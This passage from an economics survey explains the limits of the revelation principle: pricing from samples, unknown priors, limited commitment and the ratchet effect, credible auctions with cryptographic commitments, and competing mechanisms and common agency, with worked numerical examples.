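In *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021), Feng, Hartline and Li measured the gap between the revenue that truthful and non-truthful mechanisms can guarantee. A seller with one buyer does not know the distribution of the buyer's value but has one random draw s from it, such as an earlier customer's value. In a truthful mechanism, the seller sets a price based on s. For distributions without heavy upper tails, the best such pricing rule guarantees about 65 percent of the revenue the seller would earn if they knew the distribution.

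The three researchers instead have the buyer accept or refuse a price of 0.824s before seeing s. A buyer who knows that values average m accepts if their own value is at least 0.824m, so the cutoff reflects the buyer's knowledge of the market although the seller never learns m. If values are uniform between 0 and 100, buyers with values above 41.2 accept and the seller earns 24.2, compared with 25 from the best price. In general, the rule guarantees 77 percent of the revenue from the best price, and the revelation gap is between 16 and 31 percent. Some buyers regret accepting. For example, a buyer who values the good at 45 might have to pay 80.

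### Two possible priors are already too many

Whitmeyer studied a designer who knows only that the prior belongs to some set, while the agents know the true prior. A direct mechanism asks agents only for their types, and honest reporting must be an equilibrium under every prior in the set.

Requiring BIC under every prior in the set is no harder than requiring it under one if all the priors give each type the same beliefs about the other agents, because the BIC inequalities are then identical. Whitmeyer proves that different priors almost never give the same beliefs. Suppose two agents each have at least two types, and priors p and q both give every combination of types a positive probability and lead to the same beliefs. Since each type of agent 1 has the same beliefs about agent 2 under p and q, the ratio of p to q cannot depend on agent 2's type. By the same argument with the agents swapped,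 it cannot depend on agent 1's type. The ratio is therefore constant, and since each prior's probabilities sum to 1, p and q are identical.

With at least two such agents, the revelation principle holds in every problem only if the designer knows the prior. For any set containing more than one prior, Whitmeyer constructs a problem with private values in which truthful direct mechanisms do worse than some other mechanism. This is true even if the designer assumes the best equilibrium and the most favorable prior.

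A simpler example of his shows what a direct mechanism leaves out. In one numerical version, agent 2's type is A or B, but agent 2 wants outcome A whatever its type. Agent 1 and the designer both want the outcome to match agent 2's type. The chance that the type is A is either 80 or 20 percent, and both agents know which, but the designer does not. If the designer lets agent 1 choose, the outcome matches 80 percent of the time under either prior. In a truthful direct mechanism, agent 2's report cannot affect the outcome, because both types would make the report that favors A, and agent 1 has no private type to report. Always choosing A then matches 80 percent of the time under one prior and 20 percent under the other, and a coin toss matches half the time under both. Like a trader on eBay, agent 1 knows something useful about the market that a report of valuations does not include.

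### Asking the traders for the prior

The designer could ask agent 1 which prior is true. Whitmeyer shows that if each report includes the prior as well as the agent's type, the revelation principle holds under the same conditions as when the designer knows the prior, and it is enough to assume that agents play the equilibrium the designer prefers. Others had already built mechanisms that ask agents about the distribution. Jaewon Choi and Taesung Kim did so in 1999 for efficient decisions about a public good. In 2005, Bernard Caillaud and Jacques Robert showed how a seller who does not know the distribution can run the revenue-maximizing auction.

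A simple mechanism asks both traders for the prior as well as their own values. If they name the same prior, the platform applies the second-best rule for that prior, and if they disagree, it cancels the sale. A trader who expects the other to name the true prior gains nothing by naming a different one. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and in it the platform does as well as if it had known the prior. The traders could also agree on a false prior, and more elaborate mechanisms in the literature are designed to rule out such equilibria.

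By Hartline's measure, mechanisms like these can raise the guarantee to essentially 100 percent, which would make the random proposer look poor. He treats this as a flaw in the model. Feng and Hartline say such results depend on taking Bayesian Nash equilibrium too literally, and call the mechanisms "fragile and impractical". If one trader thinks values run up to 100 and the other thinks 101, the simple version above cancels every sale. In the random-proposer mechanism, the same mistake raises the seller's asking price by 0.5. Feng and Hartline suggest considering only formats that people commonly use, such as auctions in which winners pay their bids.

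This objection is about realism, since nothing in the formal model forbids asking traders about the prior. It does not give the theory a precise line between acceptable mechanisms and tricks. In bilateral trade that line matters little, because truthful direct mechanisms guarantee nothing and the random proposer is plainly acceptable. The line matters more when looking for the best mechanism, and nobody yet knows which practical mechanism has the highest guarantee.

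### Where truthful rules lose little

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer can achieve if agents may hold any beliefs about one another, including beliefs that fit no common prior. In settings they call separable, a mechanism must then make honesty best for each agent given the others' true types, which with private values is the same as DSIC. A setting is separable, for example, if the designer wants one particular outcome for each list of types, or if agents' payoffs are linear in money and the designer can make any payments. The platform fits neither case, since it accepts different outcomes in different markets and cannot pay a subsidy. Bergemann and Morris note that the result fails in some settings where the budget must balance.

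A platform can do well with truthful rules and no subsidy if it has many traders or a little information. Hartline describes a mechanism that R. Preston McAfee published in 1992 for markets with many buyers and sellers. If k trades are worthwhile, the platform gives up the least valuable one and uses that pair's values to set prices for the rest. It achieves at least 1 − 1/k of the first-best gains, or 90 percent when ten trades are worthwhile. With one buyer and one seller, k is at most 1, so the mechanism guarantees no gains.

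*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) considers a platform that knows the medians of the two distributions. If each trader accepts a posted price with probability at least p, that price achieves at least a fraction p of the first-best gains from trade. When the seller's median is below the buyer's, each trader accepts any price between the medians at least half the time, so such a price achieves at least half the first best. Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski showed that when the medians are in the opposite order, posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the first best, even if the platform knows both distributions.

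A seller who does not know the distribution of bidders' values may be able to guarantee as much revenue with an ordinary second-price auction as with any other mechanism. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, Nir Bachrach and four co-authors suppose that bidders' values lie between 0 and 100 and come independently from the same unknown distribution, about which the seller knows one summary figure. If that figure is the average of the second-highest value, a second-price auction earns exactly that amount under every distribution with that average, and no mechanism can guarantee more.

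If the seller instead knows the average of the highest value, the best choice is a second-price auction with a random reserve price. Suppose there are two bidders and this average is 50. Without a reserve, the seller earns only 8.58 on average in the worst case, where each bidder's value has a 29 percent chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0. The random reserve guarantees an average of 20.95. A fixed reserve could lose many sales if values lie just below it, whereas a random one would lose only some of them.

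Even a seller who knew the distribution might be unable to earn more than 20.95 with any BIC auction. Suppose each bidder's value is at least x with probability 11.09/x, for any x from 11.09 to 100. Every price in that range earns the same expected revenue from one bidder, so the virtual value is zero everywhere except at 100, where it is 100. The seller's highest expected revenue is then 20.95, which is 100 times the chance that at least one bidder has a value of 100.

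The equality also holds if the bidders' values are correlated in a way the seller does not know. A seller who knew the correlation could usually earn more by offering bets like those in Myerson's auction. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely had proved a related result in 2007. If a seller knows the distribution of values but nothing about bidders' beliefs, then under a regularity condition the best DSIC auction guarantees as much revenue as any mechanism.

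These results guarantee an amount of money, while Hartline's guarantee a fraction of the best possible amount. He illustrates the difference with a buyer whose value could be anything from 1 to 100. A price of 1 guarantees the most revenue, but if the value is 100, it earns only 1 percent of what an informed seller would get. A suitable random price guarantees 18 percent of the best revenue, but if the value is 1, it earns only 0.18 on average. For a platform that handles both postcards and cars, the guaranteed amount is of little use as a measure, because the worst case is always a market with almost nothing to gain.

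When two bidders' values come from the same regular distribution, the second-price auction guarantees half of the best possible revenue. Other auctions guarantee slightly more, and the highest guarantee found so far is 52.5 percent. No auction can guarantee more than 55.6 percent, and the auction with the highest guarantee is still unknown.

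## A seller who cannot commit to ignoring what buyers reveal

So far, the designer has always kept to the announced rules after hearing the reports. Keeping to them is harder for a seller who will deal with the same buyer again, because the seller can use what the buyer reveals today to set tomorrow's price.

### Leasing a machine twice

A tenant needs a machine for three months and values it at either 1 or 3 a month, with equal probability. The seller has no other use for the machine and does not know the tenant's value. She offers a lease for the first month, then another for the remaining two months.

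If the seller could commit, she would charge 3 a month throughout. The tenant would accept half the time, so she would expect 4.5. She does worse if she cannot commit to keeping the price at 3. When a tenant refuses that price, she concludes that the machine is worth only 1 a month to them and offers the second lease at 1 a month, since that is better than leaving the machine idle. A tenant with the high value can foresee this. Accepting 3 from the start gains them nothing, while refusing gets them two months at a price of 1, a gain of 4.

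To get the high type to report honestly, the seller would have to pay for the information. A tenant who admits to a value of 3 will be charged 3 in the second month, so their whole reward has to come in the first. That reward must be at least 4, so the first-month price can be at most −1. But at a price of −1, a low-value tenant would take the machine, collect the payment and decline the second lease, for a gain of 2.

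No other first-month terms work either. Let q₃ and q₁ be the chances of getting the machine in the first month after reporting 3 or 1, and let x₃ and x₁ be the payments. Honesty by both types requires

3q₃ − x₃ ≥ 3q₁ − x₁ + 4 and q₁ − x₁ ≥ q₃ − x₃.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2(q₃ − q₁) ≥ 4, which is impossible because two probabilities differ by at most 1. If the second lease ran for only one month, the right-hand side would be 2 and full revelation would be just possible.

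The seller can instead charge 1 in the first month. Both types accept, so she learns nothing and still thinks the two values equally likely. For the second lease, she therefore prefers a price of 3, which brings in 1.5 a month on average, to a price of 1. Her expected total is 1 + 3 = 4. People hide a high value or ability because revealing it brings tougher terms later, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. A worker who expects a good month to raise next month's quota has the same reason to hold back.

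### An agent who sometimes lies

Now suppose 80 percent of tenants have the high value. Commitment would earn the seller 7.2, and charging 1 in the first month earns 5.8. She can do better than 5.8 by charging 3 from the start, provided some high-value tenants refuse. Suppose that, of 100 tenants, 70 of the 80 with the high value accept, while the other 10 and all 20 with the low value refuse. After a refusal, the seller thinks there is a one-third chance that the tenant's value is 3. Prices of 3 and 1 then earn the same, so she is willing to keep charging 3. High-value tenants gain nothing whether they accept or refuse, so some are willing to accept and others to refuse. The seller earns 0.7 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9.

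If every high-value tenant accepted, a refusal would prove that the tenant's value was low, the seller would cut the price, and accepting would no longer be worthwhile. A few high-value tenants therefore have to refuse, as if their value were low, for the others to be willing to accept.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, prove that this pattern holds generally when there is a single agent. The designer can still ask the agent to report a type, and honesty is still one of the agent's best choices, but the agent may lie with positive probability.

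Suppose an optimal mechanism uses more messages than there are types. Each message leaves the designer with some belief about the agent, and these beliefs, weighted by how often the agent sends each message, average to the prior. With more messages than types, the agent can send some messages more often and others less often without changing that average or the belief that follows any message. The designer therefore reacts to each message as before, and the agent is no worse off, because each type was already indifferent among the messages it sent. The designer's payoff is linear in the size of the change, so it must be constant, since the mechanism was optimal. The change can therefore continue until some message is never sent. Repeating this leaves no more messages than types, and each message can then be named after a different type that sends it.

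The argument fails when there is a second agent, because changing how often the first agent sends each message also changes what the second agent can expect, and the second agent is not generally indifferent. Bester and Strausz found a counterexample in which only one of the agents has private information. *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2008) shows that the result survives in that setting if the parties can pay one another, but not if two or more agents have private information.

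### Choosing what the seller learns

A designer who cannot commit to ignoring information may prefer to receive less of it. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, Bester and Strausz (2003) give the example of an employer who promises a wage for each report the worker can make but chooses the speed of work, y, only after hearing the report. The worker is equally likely to be slow or fast. Output net of the employer's other costs is 10y − y² with a slow worker and 10y − y²/4 with a fast one. Working at speed y costs a slow worker y²/5 and a fast one y²/6.

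| What the employer can do | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|
| Commit to the speeds in advance | 40.1 |
| Hear reports through a noisy device | 28.7 |
| Hear reports directly, with slow workers lying half the time | 27.5 |
| Hear nothing | 27.2 |
| Hear honest reports directly | 26.3 |

The employer can get honest reports here, but does better without any. An employer who is sure that a worker is fast sets a speed of 20, so fast workers will admit they are fast only for a very high wage.

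Workers report honestly to the noisy device, which always passes on "fast" but changes about a fifth of "slow" reports to "fast". When slow workers choose whether to lie, they must be indifferent between the two results, since otherwise they would always choose the better one. With the device, they need only accept the gamble as a whole. A slow worker gains about 1.02 when the device passes on the report correctly and loses 4.01 when it doesn't, for an average of zero.

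Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, build a complete revelation principle on this idea. In their model, the designer can commit to the rules for the current period but not for later ones, and the agent's type does not change. Their canonical mechanism works as follows.

1. The agent privately reports a type.
2. The mechanism draws a belief, meaning a probability for each possible type, at random according to a disclosure rule that depends on the report.
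3. It then draws the allocation and payment according to a rule that depends only on that belief.
4. The designer sees the belief and the allocation, but not the report.

Doval and Skreta prove that this form can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any such game, with an agent who always takes part and tells the truth. Each announced belief must follow from Bayes' rule, so the announced beliefs average to the prior. An ordinary direct mechanism is the special case in which the announced belief always assigns probability one to the reported type.

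The designer sees the allocation as well as the announced belief, so the allocation can depend on the report only through that belief. If the allocation carried more information about the agent's type, the announced belief would be wrong. A designer who wants to tailor the allocation closely to the type therefore has to learn more about it, whereas a designer with full commitment can tailor the allocation and ignore what it reveals. The proof also needs a public random draw, such as a coin toss that both parties see, to replace messages whose only role was to coordinate later play.

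Earlier researchers had to keep track of complicated mixed strategies. In the canonical form, the seller chooses a distribution of beliefs, subject to the usual conditions for honesty and participation. The leasing problem shows how much easier this is. Let μ be the seller's belief that the tenant's value is 3, and return to the case where the two values are equally likely. As in the optimal auction, the seller must leave the high type what it could gain by claiming to be low. This is 2 for every month in which she leases to a low type, so a first-month lease adds

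(1 + 2μ) − 2(1 − μ) = 4μ − 1.

In the second lease she charges 3 if μ is at least 1/3, which adds 6μ. Otherwise she charges 1, which adds 2(4μ − 1). The total is 10μ − 1 for beliefs of at least 1/3 and less than 10μ − 1 for lower beliefs. Since the beliefs average 1/2, no scheme can earn more than 10 × 1/2 − 1 = 4. Charging 1 and learning nothing earns 4, so it is optimal. The same calculation with 80 percent high types gives a maximum of 6.9, so the plan with occasional lies is also optimal.

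Doval and Skreta apply the method to a seller who has one durable good and two periods to sell it. Skreta showed in 2006 that posting a price in each period was best, but assumed that the seller sees the buyer's message. When the mechanism can hide the message from the seller, the seller can do strictly better by combining posted prices with rationing, so that some buyers who are willing to pay do not get the good at once. *Optimal Mechanism for the Sale of a Durable Good* (Doval and Skreta, 2019) shows that posted prices are optimal again when the seller can keep making offers indefinitely. Their later paper, *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment: Markov Environments* (2024), extends the principle to agents whose types change over time.

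### Inventing a second-highest bid

A seller who will never meet the buyer again can still cheat during the sale. Suppose two bidders in a sealed second-price auction bid 100 and 30. The seller can tell the winner that the other bid was 99 and collect 99 instead of 30, and the winner has no way of knowing. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

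In Akbarpour and Li's model, the seller contacts bidders privately. Each bidder sees only their own messages, whether they won, and what they paid. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder sees could also have happened under an honest seller, given some values for the other bidders. An auction is credible if no safe deviation raises the seller's expected revenue.

They then ask which credible auctions earn as much as Myerson's optimal auction when bidders have independent private values from the same regular distribution and only the winner pays. They call the answer a trilemma because an optimal auction can have any two of the properties below but not all three.

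| Auction, with the optimal reserve price | Each bidder acts only once | Honesty is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price, sealed bids | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Among auctions in which each bidder acts only once, the first-price auction is the only optimal one that is credible. If the winner's payment depended on the other bids, a seller holding all the bids could charge the highest payment consistent with the winner's bid. The payment must therefore depend only on the winner's bid, and a bidder who pays their own bid has a reason to bid below their value.

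This result limits the use of the revelation principle when bidders do not trust the seller. Every bidder acts only once in a direct mechanism, so the truthful version of the ascending auction is a sealed second-price auction. That auction is not credible, because the seller learns how high the winner would have gone. The truthful version of the first-price auction, in which the winner pays half of their own report, is still credible.

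In an ascending auction, the seller can still pretend that a rival is bidding, but she risks losing the sale. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 100, the reserve price is 50, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at 60. The remaining bidder would pay 60. If she invents bids up to 70, this bidder stays in with probability 3/4, so the seller's expected revenue falls to 52.50. Without a reserve price, inventing bids could be profitable. If the second-to-last bidder dropped out at 20, the seller could invent bids up to 50 and expect 31.25 instead of 20. Akbarpour and Li generalize the point. Staying in up to one's value remains the best strategy against any deviation that no bidder could detect. If such a deviation were profitable, the seller could have announced it as the rule, so the original auction would not have been optimal.

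Credibility also rules out the simple form of the bets that extract the full surplus from bidders with correlated values, because the seller can lie to each bidder about the other's report. Akbarpour and Li show that holding the auction over several rounds does not generally solve this problem.

### Sellers with secrets of their own

The first-price auction loses its advantage when the seller also has private information, such as how much they value keeping the house they are selling. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, prove that if the seller's cost is private and can take any value in a range, no auction in which each bidder acts only once is both optimal and credible.

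In their example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a reserve price of 1, and high-value bidders then bid 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 receives a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder. If she follows the rules, she earns 5/3. If she instead tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2, she sells for 2 half the time and otherwise accepts the first bid, for an average of 11/6. The second bidder cannot detect the lie, because a seller with a cost of 0.7 would have named the same reserve.

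The ascending auction is still credible. A seller who knows that the first bidder will pay a certain price does best to ask the second to beat it and then let them compete, as the rules require. Publicly announcing the reserve price also makes the first-price auction credible again. Banchio and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why informal sales, where such announcements are often impractical, tend to involve several rounds of contact.

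Ascending auctions reveal more about losing bidders than the seller needs to set the price, as Nakamura and Okamoto (2026) show in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*. Suppose that three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1. The bidder with a value of 1 drops out first, which reveals that value, although the price would be 10 even if the value were 2. The seller can hide the lowest values by asking whether anyone's value is at least 100, then 99, and so on, and stopping once she has found the price. But she then learns that the winner's value is 100 before she reaches the price of 10, and can charge 100 by claiming that a rival had the same value.

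Nakamura and Okamoto prove that the conflict is unavoidable for second-price sales with at least three bidders and three possible values, if the seller communicates privately and uses no randomness. Suppose two bidders have the highest possible value. If the third bidder's value is lower, its exact amount doesn't affect the result, so privacy requires that bidder to give the same answer for every lower value. The first useful question must therefore be whether a bidder has the highest possible value, and a bidder who says yes gives the seller the information she needs to overcharge.

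### Locked bids and lost deposits

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. A cryptographic commitment hides a bid until the bidder supplies a key, and the bidder cannot change the bid after committing to it. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses these commitments in a second-price auction with a reserve. In the first round, bidders send their commitments to the seller, who passes them on to the other bidders. In the second round, everyone supplies their keys, so the winner can check the price.

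The seller can no longer invent a bid after seeing the real ones, but she can submit fake locked bids in advance and refuse to open any that turn out to be too high. The auction therefore requires a deposit for each bid, and if a bid stays locked, its deposit goes to someone other than the seller.

Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is uniform between 0 and 100, and the reserve price is 50. An honest seller earns 25 on average. A seller who adds a fake bid of 60 sells for 60 when the real bid is higher. When the real bid is between 50 and 60, she leaves the fake locked and sells for 50. She earns 29 without a deposit. In general, a fake bid of b changes her expected revenue by

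(b − 50)(100 − b − d)/100

when she loses a deposit of d for leaving it locked, as long as d is at most 50. Any deposit below 50 leaves some fake bid slightly above the reserve that is worth making. A deposit of 50, equal to the reserve price itself, removes the gain from fake bids, however many she submits.

Ferreira and Weinberg prove that their auction is optimal, credible and dominant-strategy incentive compatible when the distribution of values has no heavy upper tail. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) shows that no deposit smaller than theirs is enough for every such distribution. For somewhat heavier tails, Ferreira and Weinberg can guarantee only that the seller's gain from cheating is as small as desired, and their construction fails for regular distributions in general.

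Part of the difficulty is that a seller who communicates privately can show different fake bids to different bidders. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024) remove the seller's remaining gain when valuations have somewhat heavier tails by having everyone post their commitments on a public channel, such as a blockchain. The 2025 paper extends the method to sales of several items, such as identical items for bidders who each want one, and shows that a public record is essential in those sales.

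Real bidders can also refuse to open their bids after seeing what others have opened. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) points out that any such scheme must therefore either force the bids open or impose a penalty large enough to make opening worthwhile. It adds that the scheme must have the money for any payments it promises, since bidders who doubt they will be paid have different incentives.

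## Two sellers competing for the same buyer

Every case so far has had a single designer. Now suppose two shops sell the same camera to 100 customers, each of whom values it at 100. The shops pay 50 for each camera and both charge 80. The customers split equally between them, so each shop earns 1,500. If shop 2 cut its price to 70, it would win every customer and earn 2,000. But suppose each shop promises to match any lower price that a customer reports from the other. If shop 2 then cut its price to 70, shop 1's customers would stay and pay 70, and shop 2 would earn only 1,000. So neither shop cuts its price, and customers never have a lower price to report.

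The revelation principle suggests a simpler rule, in which shop 1 asks for each customer's valuation and sells the camera for 80 to anyone who reports at least 80. While shop 2 charges 80, every customer gets the same result as before, and reporting honestly is a best choice. But shop 2 now gains by cutting its price to 70, because customers can no longer report the cut to shop 1. The old equilibrium depended on customers being able to send that report, even though they never had to.

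Real sellers collect information about their rivals from buyers. In his survey *Competing Mechanisms*, Peters describes a travel website that refunded the difference if a competitor later cut the price of a flight. He also found Amazon offering a two-year computer warranty for $77.99, and then what seemed to be the same cover for $56.99 to a shopper who had not taken the first offer. Such a shopper may not want a warranty, or may know that another store sells one for less.

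### Why the simulation argument fails

With one designer, the proof of the revelation principle uses a direct mechanism that computes, from each reported type, the message that type would have sent. With two sellers, the message also depends on the other seller's offer. Suppose a buyer wants only one painting and values seller 1's at 80 and seller 2's at 70. If seller 2 charges 40, the buyer can gain 30 there and will pay seller 1 at most 50. If seller 2 charges 30, the buyer will pay seller 1 at most 40. If the buyer reports only the value of 80, seller 1 cannot tell which case applies.

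Peck's (1997) *A Note on Competing Mechanisms and the Revelation Principle* gives an example in which a customer's lie leads to an outcome that no simple truthful mechanism can reproduce. Three customers value firm 1's product at 0, 1.50 and, say, 4 dollars. Firm 1 asks its visitors for their valuations. It charges 2 dollars to a visitor who reports 4, but only 1 dollar to one who reports 1.50 when the only other visitor reports 0. If two visitors report the same value, it sells nothing. Firm 2 chooses its rule at random and announces it, which affects who visits firm 1.

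When firm 2's rule attracts the customer with value 1.50, the customer with value 4 can safely claim 1.50 at firm 1 and pay 1 dollar. When firm 2 has nothing to sell, the customer with value 1.50 may also be at firm 1, and two identical reports would prevent a sale, so the customer with value 4 reports honestly and pays 2 dollars. In both situations, firm 1's visitors may be the customers with values 0 and 4. A truthful mechanism that asks only for valuations would then receive the same reports and have to charge the same price.

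Peck notes that one firm may be unable to switch to a truthful rule on its own, even when firms choose their rules without randomizing. Firm 2 might ask its customers whether firm 1 is holding an auction or asking for valuations, and set its terms accordingly. If firm 1 replaced its auction with the equivalent truthful rule, firm 2's terms would change, and some of firm 1's customers might leave.

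### An option that nobody chooses

*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives a small example in which the buyer has no private information. Each of two sellers supplies the buyer with X, Y or Z. The table gives the payoffs of seller 1, seller 2 and the buyer, in that order.

| | Seller 2 supplies X | Seller 2 supplies Y | Seller 2 supplies Z |
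|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 supplies X | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Seller 1 supplies Y | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Seller 1 supplies Z | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Since the buyer has only one type, a direct mechanism allows only one report, and each seller can offer only one item. The sellers cannot both offer Y in equilibrium, because either would earn 2 instead of 1 by switching to X. If neither seller randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to offer Z, and everyone gets 0.

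Now let each seller offer the buyer a choice between Y and Z. The buyer takes Y from both, and everyone gets 1. If seller 2 adds X to the menu or offers only X, the buyer combines it with Z from seller 1 for a payoff of 10, and seller 2 loses 1. No menu without X earns seller 2 more than 1. The two menus are therefore an equilibrium, even though the buyer takes Z from neither seller.

Restricting sellers to direct mechanisms can also create equilibria that would not otherwise exist. Suppose each seller offers a single item, choosing X with probability 1/12, Y with probability 5/12 and Z with probability 1/2. Every item then earns a seller 5/12 on average, so neither can do better with a different single item. But a seller who offered both Y and Z would earn 5/6 on average. The buyer sees what the other seller is offering and would choose Z if it is X, which earns the seller 5, and Y if it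 is Y, which earns the seller 1.

### Asking the buyer about the other seller

Preston McAfee suggested in 1993 that a buyer's type should include what the buyer knows about the rest of the market. This can lead to an infinite regress, because seller 2's rule may depend on what buyers say about seller 1's rule, which may in turn depend on what they say about seller 2's.

In *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms* (1996, published in 1999), Epstein and Peters proved that a language nevertheless exists that can describe every such rule. If agents report their market information in this language along with their valuations, any equilibrium has an equivalent in which they report truthfully. The language identifies a rival's rule by the payoffs it makes possible. Peters explains the idea with a simple case, and the numbers below are added to illustrate it. Seller 1 can use rule a or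 b, seller 2 can use rule 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Seller 2 uses rule 1 | Seller 2 uses rule 2 | Seller 2 uses rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 uses a | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Seller 1 uses b | 7 | 10 | 5 |

Seller 1 first asks for the highest payoff the buyer could get under either of seller 1's rules. An answer of 5 means seller 2 is using rule 3, but an answer of 10 could mean rule 1 or rule 2. The buyer gets the payoff of 5 only under b, so seller 1 next asks what the buyer would get under b. The answer is 7 if seller 2 is using rule 1 and 10 if it is using rule 2. These answers do not depend on how seller 2 words its rule or on which rule seller 1 is actually using.

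In general, the complete description is the limit of an infinite sequence of such enlargements. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) say that this complexity has kept economists from using universal mechanisms in applications. Peters writes in *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games* that McAfee's idea is "right, but unusable". A designer cannot write down the incentive and participation constraints in the usual way, because the buyers' types and alternatives depend on the equilibrium the designer is trying to find.

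Pavan and Calzolari propose a shorter report when there is one buyer. The buyer states a valuation and the contracts they are accepting from the other sellers, but not the rules or menus those contracts came from. In the example with X, Y and Z, seller 1 could promise to supply Z if the buyer reports taking X from seller 2, and Y otherwise. The buyer has no reason to lie, and the sellers again both supply Y.

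This method can miss equilibria in which someone randomizes, or in which an indifferent buyer reacts to a seller's options that the buyer turned down. Pavan and Calzolari doubt that such cases matter much in practice. A shopper's purchases from one store may well depend on what they buy at another, but are less likely to depend on what they turned down there.

### Menus instead of messages

Economists call a setting with several designers and one agent common agency. Peters, in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle* (1999, published 2001), and independently Martimort and Stole (published 2002) proved that sellers in this setting don't need messages. Any equilibrium outcome of any game in which sellers compete through mechanisms is also an equilibrium outcome when each seller offers a menu of contracts and lets the buyer choose.

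The proof of this menu theorem replaces each seller's rule with the set of all contracts that the buyer could have obtained by sending some message. The buyer can still reach the same combinations of contracts, so the old choices are still optimal. If a seller switches to a different menu, the buyer can respond as they would have to a mechanism that produced the same contracts, so the switch is no more profitable than before. Unlike a direct mechanism, the menu keeps the contracts that no type chooses in equilibrium. Martimort and Stole add that a buyer who would have behaved differently when offered the same contracts in English and in French can randomize to the same effect.

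Peters also showed that equilibria in menus can remain equilibria when sellers can use more complicated mechanisms, as long as the buyer responds to them suitably.

The menu theorem narrows the search less than the revelation principle does. It does not identify the menus that sellers will offer or the contracts that a buyer will choose, and a menu may need more options than the buyer has types, as *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) points out. In the example above, the menu needed two options even though the buyer had only one type. The theorem also applies only to a single buyer.

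Martimort and Stole show that seller 1 can still use the revelation principle if seller 2's menu is fixed. Seller 1 works out how much each type of buyer would pay for seller 1's goods, given that the buyer also chooses the best option from seller 2's menu, and then solves an ordinary problem with one seller. Zhiming Feng's *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) turns this into a general method for sellers who care only about their own sales and the buyer's type. Each seller's menu must be the best response to the others' menus, and the buyer must be able to break ties in a way that suits all the sellers at once.

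The two paintings show why ties matter. Suppose the buyer's value t for seller 1's painting is spread evenly between 0 and 100, seller 2's painting is worth 10 less to the buyer, and neither seller values their own painting. If seller 2 charges 40, nobody will pay seller 1 more than 50, and 50 is seller 1's best price. If seller 1 charges 50, then 40 is seller 2's best price. But at these prices every buyer with t above 50 gains t − 50 from either painting, and each price is best only if all these buyers choose that seller. They cannot all choose both sellers, so the prices are not an equilibrium.

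When buyers are never indifferent between different combinations of contracts, Feng's method finds every equilibrium in which sellers do not randomize over menus, except those whose menus include options that no buyer type chooses. Feng calls such options "strategic shields" when they deter a rival from changing its menu. Feng applies the method to two firms that sell bundles of products. In some equilibria, the firms specialize in complementary bundles. In others, one firm makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of a base product and the other sells a menu of upgrades.

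### Several buyers and private signals

With three or more agents, sellers can learn about each other from a vote. In an example that Peters uses to explain Takuro Yamashita's 2010 work, two firms each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the other gets 3. Each of their three customers gets 2 if both firms cooperate and 0 otherwise.

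Each firm commits to doing whatever a majority of the customers recommend. The customers unanimously recommend cooperation unless one firm adopts a different rule, in which case they tell the other firm not to cooperate. A firm that deviates then gets at most 0. No customer gains by voting differently, because one vote cannot change the result. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) describes such rules as an extension of menus.

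*Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that a seller may be able to defeat this kind of punishment by telling different buyers different things. In its example, seller 1 chooses Left or Right and seller 2 chooses Up or Down. The three buyers have identical payoffs, but only buyers 1 and 2 know which of two equally likely states has occurred.

| State and seller 1's choice | Seller 2's payoff | Each buyer's payoff if seller 2 chooses Up | Each buyer's payoff if seller 2 chooses Down |
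|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Left | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| State 1, Right | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| State 2, Left | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| State 2, Right | 5 | 1 | 8 |

If sellers cannot send private signals, an equilibrium exists in which seller 2 gets only 5. To hold seller 2 to 5, seller 1 must choose Left in state 1 and Right in state 2, and can learn the state only from the buyers.

Now suppose seller 2 commits to choosing Up with probability 0.6 and Down with probability 0.4, and tells only buyer 1 the result.

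1. In state 1, if seller 2 has chosen Down, buyer 1 wants seller 1 to choose Right, which gives seller 2 a payoff of 6. In state 2, if seller 2 has chosen Up, buyer 1 wants Left, which also gives seller 2 a payoff of 6. Seller 1 therefore cannot let buyer 1's report affect the decision.
2. Buyer 3 does not know the state, so seller 1 has to rely on buyer 2.
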